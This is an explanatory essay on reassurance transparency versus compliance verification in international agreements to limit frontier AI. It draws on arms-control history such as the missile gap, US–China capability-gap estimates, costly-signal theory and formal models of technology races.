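# Transparency to reassure and inspection to catch cheating in agreements to restrain AI

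## Two reasons for rivals to show each other their AI work

In an agreement to restrain artificial intelligence (AI), states agree to slow or limit the development of the most capable AI systems. States that have or are considering such an agreement may show each other their AI work for two reasons. The first is to correct a rival's mistaken belief that they are further ahead, or moving faster, than they really are. This is *reassurance transparency*, and it can happen whether or not any limit is in force. The second is to let each side check whether the other is breaking a limit that both have accepted. This is *compliance verification*, and it assumes that a party may cheat.

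Reassurance and inspection differ in how the recipient uses the information. The same list of computer chips can reassure a rival and give it a baseline for detecting cheating, so anyone who drafts or judges a provision has to ask what the recipient will do with the information.

### What there is to show

"Frontier AI" usually means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A frontier model is the product of a *training run*, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly at each step to improve its outputs. *Compute* is the computing power this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a run is the total number of FLOPs.

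Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which a developer must report a training run or may not carry it out at all. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the owner of those 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach it. A rival who knows the chip count can therefore estimate how soon the owner could reach the threshold. The count gives only an upper limit on training, since the owner can also use the chips to run finished models for customers.

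The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, treats compute as one of the most promising things to check. Training frontier models takes a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Large clusters of chips are physical objects in large buildings, so they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. They are also easy to quantify and impossible to copy. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a checking system would need the cooperation of fairly few firms. The board is much less hopeful about looking inside the models, because it judges present techniques too weak to prove a model's inner workings to another party.

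States can share or collect such facts in several ways. A *declaration* is a state's own statement of what it has or does, such as a list of its AI chips by type and site. A *notification* is a report of a single event, such as the start of a large training run, sent before the event or soon after it. In one scheme the board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check that notice before switching them on. In a *data exchange*, both sides hand over declarations in the same format on fixed dates. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it uses without the other side's help. In an *on-site inspection*, people from one party or an international body go inside the other party's facility.

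### Two ways into the same race

Suppose two states each own 100,000 AI chips and would gladly stay at that number if the other did. But each believes the other has 200,000, so both start building. Satellite images then show each government its rival's construction, which seems to confirm what it believed. The two states end up in a race that neither wanted, even though neither has lied or broken a promise.

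*Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), an arms control lexicon from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes an arms race as countries in political conflict adding to their forces in response to a "perceived growth" in each other's preparations. Because the same forces can serve for attack or defence, each side tends to read the other's growth as a sign of aggressive intent. The perception of growth can be wrong from the start, as it was in the American "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s.

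In a different case, the two states know each other's numbers exactly and have signed an agreement to stay at 100,000 chips. Each still suspects that the other will put 50,000 more in an unmarked warehouse. An accurate count of the declared chips doesn't address this worry, which is about undeclared chips and what the rival may do next month. A good chance of discovering the warehouse early enough to respond would help.

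A photograph of a new data centre is consistent with either case, so outsiders and governments can easily mistake one for the other, but the remedies differ. In the first case, accurate information is enough if the other side believes it. In the second, a state that complied in March can stop complying in June, so the checking has to go on for as long as the limit does. Governments may well have both worries at once.

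### One list, two uses

Suppose one of these states gives the other a list of 40 data centres, with the type and number of chips in each, 100,000 in total. The other state's analysts had assumed twice as many. If they believe the list, their state has much less reason for a crash programme. Two years later the two states sign a limit, and inspectors use the same list to look for violations. At one site they count 4,000 chips where the list declared 2,500.

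Tulliu and Schmalberger regard data declarations in general as valuable in themselves, for the openness they provide, and as the basis for on-site inspections. Under START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the two sides first exchanged figures, and baseline inspections then confirmed them.

The two uses require different information in the list. A total and a rate of growth, even in round numbers, may be enough to correct an overestimate. An inspector needs dated figures for each site and, above all, needs to know whether anything is missing, because a list can omit a warehouse even if every entry is correct.

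Even a simple transparency measure can provide some check on what states report. Since 1991 the UN Register of Conventional Arms has asked states to report, voluntarily, how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they import and export. There are no inspections, but one country's reported exports should match another's reported imports, so a false entry might stand out.

If a government volunteers a list of its AI chips out of goodwill, inspectors may later hold it to every figure. Officials who foresee this have a reason to disclose less at first, or to be vaguer, which makes the disclosure less reassuring. It would be sensible for governments to agree in advance whether early figures can later count as evidence.

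### Where the distinction comes from

Arms controllers have separated "confidence-building" from "verification" for decades, though never very cleanly. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the first term's entry into diplomatic language to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement among 35 states on security in Europe. But the term was in use at least as early as 1955, when the UN General Assembly's *Regulation, Limitation and Balanced Reduction of All Armed Forces and All Armaments*, a committee report, included a draft resolution urging early agreement on "confidence-building measures". The leading examples were President Eisenhower's plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange military blueprints and inspect each other from the air, and Marshal Bulganin's plan for control posts at strategic centres. Inspection was therefore treated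 as a form of confidence-building from the beginning. The same draft stated that inspection and control work best in an atmosphere "free of fear and suspicion", which implies that reassuring rivals also helps inspectors catch cheating.

The Helsinki Final Act is the classic example of transparency meant to reassure. It required states to announce military manoeuvres of 25,000 or more troops 21 days ahead, and they could invite foreign observers if they wished. It did not limit the size of exercises, much as a compute threshold can require a report without forbidding anything. In Stockholm in 1986, the participating states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and added inspections that the host could not refuse.

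Verification has a different history. According to Tulliu and Schmalberger, states that signed arms agreements before the Second World War mostly trusted one another to honour them. After the war, governments came to believe that good faith was not enough and turned to checks on compliance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check compliance by national technical means and not to interfere with each other's. By May 1988, confidence-building and verification were distinct enough subjects that the UN Disarmament Commission drafted guidelines on the first and recommendations on the second as separate texts in a single session. *A catalyst to spur further positive action* covers that session.

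The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France agreed on definitions of transparency and verification measures in the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), though they gave the glossary no legal status. It defines a *transparency measure* as a rule or step, voluntary or agreed, by which a state tells others what it has, does or intends, with the aim of "enhancing predictability, confidence, trust and security". A *verification measure* is a provision of an international agreement or arrangement for gathering or using data to assess whether a participant is in compliance. Verification therefore requires a commitment to check conduct against, which transparency does not.

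Other definitions blur the line between verification and confidence-building. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), the lexicon's companion handbook by UNIDIR and the London verification research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying. It says verification works through detection, deterrence and confidence-building, the last by giving a state that keeps its promises an official and continuing way to show it. Tulliu and Schmalberger, meanwhile, count visits to military sites as confidence-building measures, including visits to check that banned equipment is not there. In their account, confidence-building measures are distinctive because they work on perceptions of the other side's intentions and do not change the balance of capabilities.

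The emphasis has also shifted back and forth. UNODA's *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), the consensus report of a panel of government experts that included an American and a Chinese official, says verification can promote compliance and deter, detect and help address non-compliance. That is much closer to catching cheats. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board returns to the older aims of detecting, deterring and building confidence.

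"Confidence-building" is a broader term than reassurance transparency. It includes hotlines between leaders and demilitarised zones, which may reduce the danger of war without revealing the size of a rival's programme. Reassurance transparency is the kind of confidence-building in which one rival shows the other something to correct an exaggerated fear. In 2024, even the broader category was little developed for AI. Puscas found many governments and others calling for confidence-building measures, but no advanced multilateral discussion of what those measures would contain.

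### How the two differ in practice

| | Reassurance transparency | Compliance verification |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How far along is the rival, and how fast is it moving? | Is the rival keeping to the limit? |
| Assumption about honesty | The rival may be telling the truth and lack a way to show it | The rival may cheat, and may lie about it |
| Must a limit exist first? | No | Yes |
| Error feared most | A programme goes on looking more threatening than it is | A violation passes for compliance |
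| What follows a discrepancy | A question, and perhaps a corrected figure | An investigation, and perhaps a finding of breach |

The row on honesty describes how the measures are designed, and does not mean that states using those in the left-hand column must be naive. A state with a secret programme would also want to reassure its rivals, so they still need some reason to believe what they read. A verification measure fails at its main job if an ordinary cheat can get around it, but a reassurance measure can succeed without covering every possible hiding place if it gives an honest state a convincing way to show that the worst estimates are wrong.

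Verification may even do harm. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that, in relatively rare cases, a violator may use the verification system itself to claim a "clean bill of health". Other parties then relax, even though the inspectors looked in the wrong buildings. There is no agreed answer to how much checking is enough to prevent this. Tulliu and Schmalberger note that a system meant to catch every deviation will probably need extensive and intrusive measures, while one meant to catch only cheating large enough to threaten someone needs less. For AI, the choice might be between finding every stray rack of chips and finding any hidden cluster big enough for a forbidden training run.

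The last row matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a state has declared 50,000 chips at a site, and a rival's analysts conclude from the power supply that the building could hold 70,000. If the declaration was meant only to reassure, the rival asks about the difference. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a half-empty hall or a delayed delivery. If the state gives no good answer, the rival can return to its earlier, higher estimate and plan accordingly. The state has not broken a limit on chips, because it never agreed to one.

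Under a limit of 50,000, the same gap triggers a procedure. Many arms control agreements allow a visit to clear up an ambiguity, and some allow a challenge inspection at very short notice, so that the host has little time to hide evidence. Inspectors and analysts collect the evidence, but according to Tulliu and Schmalberger, the parties themselves judge whether one of them has broken the agreement. They may then consult in private, or take the dispute to a body such as the UN Security Council if the agreement provides for it. As a last resort, they may suspend their own participation or leave.

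## Identifying which mistaken belief is driving the fear

A government alarmed by a rival's AI programme may be wrong about any of five things: how much compute the rival has, how capable its models are now, how fast they are improving, what it intends to do with them, and whether it is keeping an agreement. Officials often conflate these in a single speech or briefing. Separating them before anyone drafts a declaration is useful, because an accurate list of chips won't reassure a minister who mainly fears what the rival will do with them.

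| Belief about the rival | Evidence that could correct it | What could supply that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of compute | The number and type of chips at each site | A count, which an inspection can confirm |
| Current capability | Test results for its best models, released or not | Outside testing; for unreleased models, a notification that they exist and an inspection that includes tests |
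| Pace | A dated series of training runs and results | Notifications over a year or more, or repeated counts |
| Intentions | Conduct that a hostile state would find too costly to imitate | No count, notification or inspection supplies it directly |
| Compliance | Signs that declared sites are within the limit and that there are no others | An inspection, backed by national technical means |

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. It notes that ruling out secret data centres might mean tracking large amounts of compute by fairly invasive methods.

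Chip numbers are also a poor guide to capability, since two developers can get quite different models out of the same hardware. Outsiders can test a released model, but an unreleased one is much harder to judge. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in June, a rival who watches only releases will have underestimated the company for five months. This delay is the *monitoring lag*, and the rival can't shorten it without spying or getting help from the company or the company's government. A developer's claims about its models can't replace tests. The AI expert Missy Cummings, whose warning appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries might then spend heavily trying to match advances that never happened.

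A rival needs at least two dated observations, and preferably many, to judge how fast the other side is advancing. A count of 100,000 chips in March doesn't show whether the owner had 50,000 or 95,000 a year earlier. Even a good series of notifications may miss progress from better algorithms, which can improve models without more chips or longer training runs.

A false belief that a rival is cheating can be as damaging as real cheating. The United States gave up its biological weapons after President Nixon announced in 1969 that it would. But the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, this assumption was at least part of why the Soviet Union broke the treaty and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty did not provide for inspectors who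 could have looked inside the American laboratories.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first successful American test came 15 months later. At the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that American officials feared the Soviet Union would have several hundred of these missiles by 1961, and the United States a few dozen. A surprise attack could then destroy the American bombers on their bases and leave little to retaliate with.

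Officials had very little evidence for these numbers. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the declassified text of a joint intelligence estimate from August 1960, the agencies admitted they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs. Apart from the known test range, they couldn't positively identify a single launch site. They reasoned instead from Soviet strategy and industrial practice, and made three different forecasts. Thirteen months later, with much better information, they made a new estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

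| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Soviet ICBM launchers expected by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 200 |
| August 1960 | Director of Central Intelligence | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 700 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | 250 |

By October 1963 the agencies believed that 105 to 120 launchers were operational, according to State Department records. The lowest forecast from 1960 was nearly twice that estimate, and the Air Force's was about six times as high. Most agencies' 1961 forecasts were about right.

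The main difference was photography. American U-2 spy planes had covered only parts of the Soviet Union, but from August 1960 the United States also had working spy satellites. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 operational launchers, but in September it fell to between 10 and 25. Kaplan and the historian John Prados put the true number of Soviet ICBMs at four.

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but according to Kaplan, the defence secretary, the CIA director and other senior officials understood by about March 1961 that it did not exist. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission late that year, which showed that no ICBMs were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia.

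Missile orders, however, increased after the government learned that the gap was imaginary. Early in 1961, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported plans for 500 Minutemen, the new American ICBM. By September 1967 there were 1,000 Minuteman launchers, according to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's speech on deterrence in San Francisco.

McNamara later explained the number, 1,000, in an interview held by the National Security Archive. Such a force took about seven years to design, buy and deploy, so planners had to guess what the Soviet Union would have by then. They didn't know what Moscow intended, so they planned for what they estimated it could build. The Soviet Union built less than that. McNamara conceded that the United States ended up with more than it needed, and that this eventually stimulated a massive Soviet build-up. The general in charge of the bombers and missiles had wanted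 10,000. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes a less flattering account of the choice from McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who said 1,000 was "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and that McNamara could not have shown it to be strategically necessary. Bundy's account and McNamara's may well both be true.

The photographs corrected a mistaken belief about how many missiles the Soviets had, but did little to help planners judge Soviet intentions or how fast the Soviets would be building missiles several years later. In March 1963 the intelligence agencies wrote in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that they had no evidence that Moscow was trying even to match American numbers, but the Minuteman programme continued.

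There had been an earlier sign that the problem went deeper than the count. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Union flew the same bombers past Western observers repeatedly, and American analysts came to expect 500 of them by 1961. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be building nearly that many. Other analysts decided that Moscow had switched from bombers to missiles, not that it was arming less than they had assumed. Kaplan points out that the predicted number stayed at 500. When people respond to a corrected figure by worrying about another weapon, their underlying belief is probably about the rival's intentions. A government that learns its rival has half the expected number of AI chips, and immediately starts worrying about secret algorithms, is unlikely to relax when it receives a third list.

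The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had also encouraged the American mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. According to Tim Naftali, another historian on the panel, Khrushchev bluffed because the Soviet Union was weak and feared an American attack. A state in that position doesn't want to correct its rival's exaggerated fear. When an American official publicly exposed the bluff in October 1961, Khrushchev responded by putting more pressure on the United States around the world, which Naftali believes led to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

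### The German atomic bomb

Twenty years earlier, the mistake had been about a decision. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and physicists in the United States, many of them refugees from the Nazis, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to urge an American programme, and Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

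Germany never made a comparable effort. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Hitler decided against it in June 1942, partly because the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and workers. The decision came six months before the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago.

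None of the tools in the first table would have helped much. Aerial photographs might have shown that Germany had no huge plants for making bomb material, but only after enough time had passed for such plants to appear. In 1942 the useful evidence was a private decision by the German government. Germany was at war and had no reason to reveal the decision, and its enemies would not have believed it if it had.

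The fear was reasonable at the time, and the *Bulletin* article accepts that the scientists were right to act on what little they knew in 1942. It argues that better intelligence might have delayed nuclear weapons by removing the main reason for the rush. That is plausible, but it depends on the United States not finding another reason. As with the Minuteman, removing the original fear was not enough to stop the programme. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and that August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

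### How far behind is China?

Governments trying to judge the American lead in AI have much better evidence than either generation had, but they still reach different answers. Most estimates rely on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combined many benchmark scores into one index and found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

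In April 2026, Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That doesn't necessarily contradict a lead of several months, since a percentage difference in score doesn't measure time.

A few weeks later CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind. CAISI borrowed its method from the marking of school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

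p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, a model 200 points ahead of another has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds. The figure in months comes from asking when American models had reached the same level, and DeepSeek's performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

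Estimates of how far behind this model is vary. CAISI found that it looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. The DeepSeek model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 44 and 78 on an unpublished programming test that CAISI built.

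The measured gap also depends on how it is defined. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models improve in jumps, so a Chinese release rarely scores exactly the same as an American one. Measuring to the nearest American model above or below it makes the gap too long or too short. Fitting a smooth trend line to each country's models, as CAISI also did, avoids some of this error.

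By the summer, after the Chinese company Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model, the German broadcaster DW (2026) described China as just a few months behind. All these comparisons concern models that outsiders can use. The gap between the best unreleased models could be wider or narrower. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests it may be growing, because American companies use AI to speed up their own development.

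There is a separate dispute over whether China is racing towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. In 2022 the *Bulletin* article argued that some warnings in Washington about an "AI gap" went beyond the evidence, since the United States and its allies still dominated the supply of advanced chips, influential research and the competition for talent. *Are you really in a race?* warns that Americans could launch a crash programme to beat a Chinese one, and learn afterwards that the Chinese were not racing.

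People who think the fear is sound can reply that this evidence is out of date. According to DW, China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. They can also argue, as McNamara (1967) did in *Mutual Deterrence*, that nobody can see a rival's intentions years in advance, so a prudent government prepares for the "worst plausible case".

The shrinking gap is good evidence against complacency about Chinese capability. It is weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because companies can also follow closely behind for commercial reasons, and DW reports that Chinese firms have concentrated on open-source models built with "good enough" technology. Planning for the worst plausible case would justify racing against any capable rival, whatever the evidence about its plans, and McNamara's own account of the Minuteman suggests the harm that can do.

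### Why intentions resist disclosure

Patell and Guest consider a particularly hard case, in which the United States is on course for AI so powerful that it could threaten another country's survival (they call this "trampling") but has no wish to do so. Unless the United States can convince the other country of this, that country may start a preventive war while it still can. A promise from the White House might not cover everyone the other country fears. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a company, as an extension of American state power.

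A government can disclose records of what it owns, but no record exists of what it will want in five years. Patell and Guest divide this difficulty into two problems, neither of which would go away even if Washington published every memo it had. The *power-shift problem* is that a country's good behaviour while it still needs trade, allies and a reputation may be little evidence of how it would behave once it needed none of them. The *type-shift problem* is that intentions change. In game theory, a player's "type" is its hidden character, here its willingness to exploit an overwhelming advantage. The standard models assume that this stays fixed, but governments lose elections, and officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

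The usual remedy is a *costly signal*, an act that gives information or changes incentives because it costs something. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

- *Tying hands* means accepting a cost that falls due only if the state breaks its word, such as the damage to its reputation after a public promise.
- *Sunk costs* are payments made now, whatever happens later.
- *Installment costs* are payments that fall due later, again whatever happens.
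- *Reducible costs* are payments made now that the state can recover by behaving well. The United States might, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked.

Their model shows why these signals are weak. Let V be what an aggressive government would gain by exploiting its advantage, and m the cost of the signal. If breaking a promise costs m, exploitation brings V − m and restraint brings 0, so the promise holds only if m is at least as large as V. With V at 100 and m at 10, the government breaks its promise and comes out 90 ahead. If it had paid the 10 in advance as a sunk cost, it would be choosing between 90 and −10, and would still exploit its advantage. An aggressive government also gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it will send any sunk-cost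 signal that a restrained government would send. Installment costs have the same weakness. Chips held abroad do change the incentives, but their value might seem trivial compared with the gains from powerful AI, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force.

This assumes the adversary is sure that the United States will get the advantage. A real adversary would probably doubt whether the advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the United States would use it. Suppose the adversary thinks being trampled would be eight times as bad as fighting a preventive war. It would then attack only if it put the chance of being trampled above one in eight, or 12.5 per cent. If it gives the three conditions chances of 50, 50 and 60 per cent, the combined chance is 15 per cent and it attacks. If a signal then convinces it that the chance of the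 United States using the advantage is only 40 per cent, the combined chance falls to 10 per cent and it does not attack.

Signals too weak to convince an adversary that feels certain might be enough for that. Patell and Guest suggest combining several, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over a first strike. Regular diplomacy is a weak signal by itself, but it can help with the type-shift problem because each meeting gives fresh evidence of what the current officials want. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if the adversary expects to catch up. Some signals could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for secret weapons designed by AI, other governments might conclude that such weapons were coming.

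### When the fear is accurate or useful

Sometimes the frightened government is right. The intelligence that dispelled fears of a missile gap in 1961 also strengthened US agencies' belief that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. An honest Soviet declaration that autumn would have reassured Washington but not Western Europe.

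A rival can also be less worried than the facts warrant. American analysts had expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A truthful Soviet progress report in 1948 would have caused alarm. For the same reason, a state whose unreleased AI models are 18 months ahead of its rival's should hesitate to open its laboratories if the rival believes the lead is six months. Before a government offers openness as reassurance, its officials need to check whether the facts are more or less alarming than the other side believes. If they are more alarming, a limit that both sides can check is more useful than disclosure alone.

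In other cases, the figure is wrong but benefits people at home. Kaplan argues that the US Air Force had a direct interest in high estimates of the Soviet missile force because they justified more American missiles and bombers, and it leaked those estimates to the press. Democrats used the supposed missile gap against a Republican administration. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that suggested there was no gap, but could not publish them without revealing how the United States had got them. Even after satellites had convinced most officials that the estimates were too high, Air Force intelligence officers kept showing slides of Siberian buildings, including a medieval tower, that they said might conceal a missile.

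Most of these people may have believed what they said. McNamara privately described those in the Pentagon who created the myth of a missile gap as "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic", and engineers working on Air Force missile contracts sincerely believed that they were behind. Sincerity makes the problem harder to fix, because people who believe in a threat and have a budget at stake can keep finding new evidence for it.

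Accurate estimates can also be discounted when the people making them have a stake in the result. The Army and Navy had the lowest estimates, which were the closest to the truth, but other officials discounted them because neither service wanted the money to go to Air Force missiles. The CIA's satellite evidence was harder to dismiss, and the agency had no missiles of its own to buy. AI companies seeking subsidies and armed services seeking new systems could have the same incentives the Air Force had. A declaration of chips or training runs is more likely to change policy if the receiving government has it assessed by officials whose budgets do not depend on the threat.

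## Checking whether disclosure would calm the race or speed it up

Suppose a government believes its rival is far ahead in AI when the two are almost level. An honest disclosure would correct this exaggerated fear, but it might not make either side more careful. A government that thought it had already lost may now decide it can win if it hurries. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of technology races that help show when this is likely. The models can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they identify what an official should find out before recommending disclosure.

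### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. At η = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

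A team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams usually differ by more than they could gain from dropping their precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team would do better by changing its own safety level alone. For two teams with η = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability, μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
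|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

To see why full knowledge is so dangerous, suppose one team leads by 0.3 and both know it. If the leader took every precaution, its rival could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. With η = 1, the rival would much prefer a 70 per cent chance of a safe win to certain defeat. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. At that level the rival could not overtake it even by giving up every precaution, but the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

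A team that knows only its own capability can't see that a rival is close behind. It takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the others are weak too. For large μ, it is less common for all the teams to be weak than for two teams to be close in capability.

Disclosure can still help in this model if enmity is low. With η = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when all teams know each other's. At μ = 2, disclosure raises the chance from 19 to 23 per cent.

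These results depend on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the others later, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Most important, the highest score wins for certain, so a team that gets even slightly ahead by cutting its precautions takes the whole prize.

### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. State i has research capability xᵢ, again between 0 and μ, and chooses safety sᵢ. Its performance is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ, and its chance of winning follows a logistic contest function:

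P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

The number m measures the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state whose performance is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the race approaches Armstrong's model, in which the better performer always wins.

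The payoffs are the same as before, so state i expects

sᵢ · P(i wins) + (1 − η) · sⱼ · P(j wins)

Two equally capable states with η = 0.9, both taking full precautions, each expect a payoff of 0.55. If one cuts its safety to 0.8 when m = 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50 to 55 per cent and its expected payoff falls to 0.48. When m = 6, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 77 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.64, so both states have the same incentive to cut safety.

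Emery-Xu and his co-authors solved the model for three levels of knowledge:

- *Unknown capabilities.* Neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same level of safety. This is never more dangerous than private information.
- *Private information.* Each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Strong states take more precautions and weak ones gamble. As m grows without limit, a state's safety approaches x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1.
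- *Public information.* Both states know both capabilities, and the gap between them, Δ, determines what they do. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/η, again up to 1, so a narrow lead means few precautions.

Disclosure makes two states' private information public, which can calm the race or speed it up depending on how close they are. If they are far apart, the laggard learns that cutting corners won't let it catch up, and the leader has room to be careful. But each learns that a small cut in safety could win the race if they are close.

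The danger from close rivals depends heavily on m. When luck plays a large part, even closely matched states gain little by cutting corners, so they stay fairly safe, as the example with m = 1 shows. Weak states that can't see their rivals respond much less when decisiveness falls. Public information is therefore safer than private information at low and moderate m, and more dangerous only when m is high.

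In the paper's main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, disclosure becomes the riskier choice at m = 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.48, which is the average capability gap between two states picked at random from this range, wins about 95 per cent of the time. So disclosure is riskier only when a state with an average lead is almost certain to win.

The threshold of 6 applies only to those values of μ and η. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also give a condition for perfectly decisive races, in which public information is riskier if μ is greater than [(η + 1)³ + η²]/3η. At η = 0.9, μ would have to exceed 2.84, which doesn't fit their own simulation. Armstrong's formulas for the same extreme case give a threshold of about μ = 1.44, where the risk is about 49 per cent with either kind of information. If that is right, the extra danger from disclosure in the simulation is greatest when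 m is high but finite.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain people sound about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose sharply, and in 1945 the government carried out the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

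For AI, each government's beliefs about decisiveness matter more than its true value. If officials on both sides think that whoever is a month ahead at some critical moment will dominate the world, they will behave as if m were very high. Telling them that they are level could then be a serious mistake. If they expect a long contest with many setbacks and chances to catch up, the same disclosure is much safer.

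The paper's historical cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. There may be other reasons for that, since the superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons. The paper also suggests that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the missile race of the 1950s and 1960s, but the United States kept building up its Minuteman missiles after the missile gap scare ended, which makes that doubtful.

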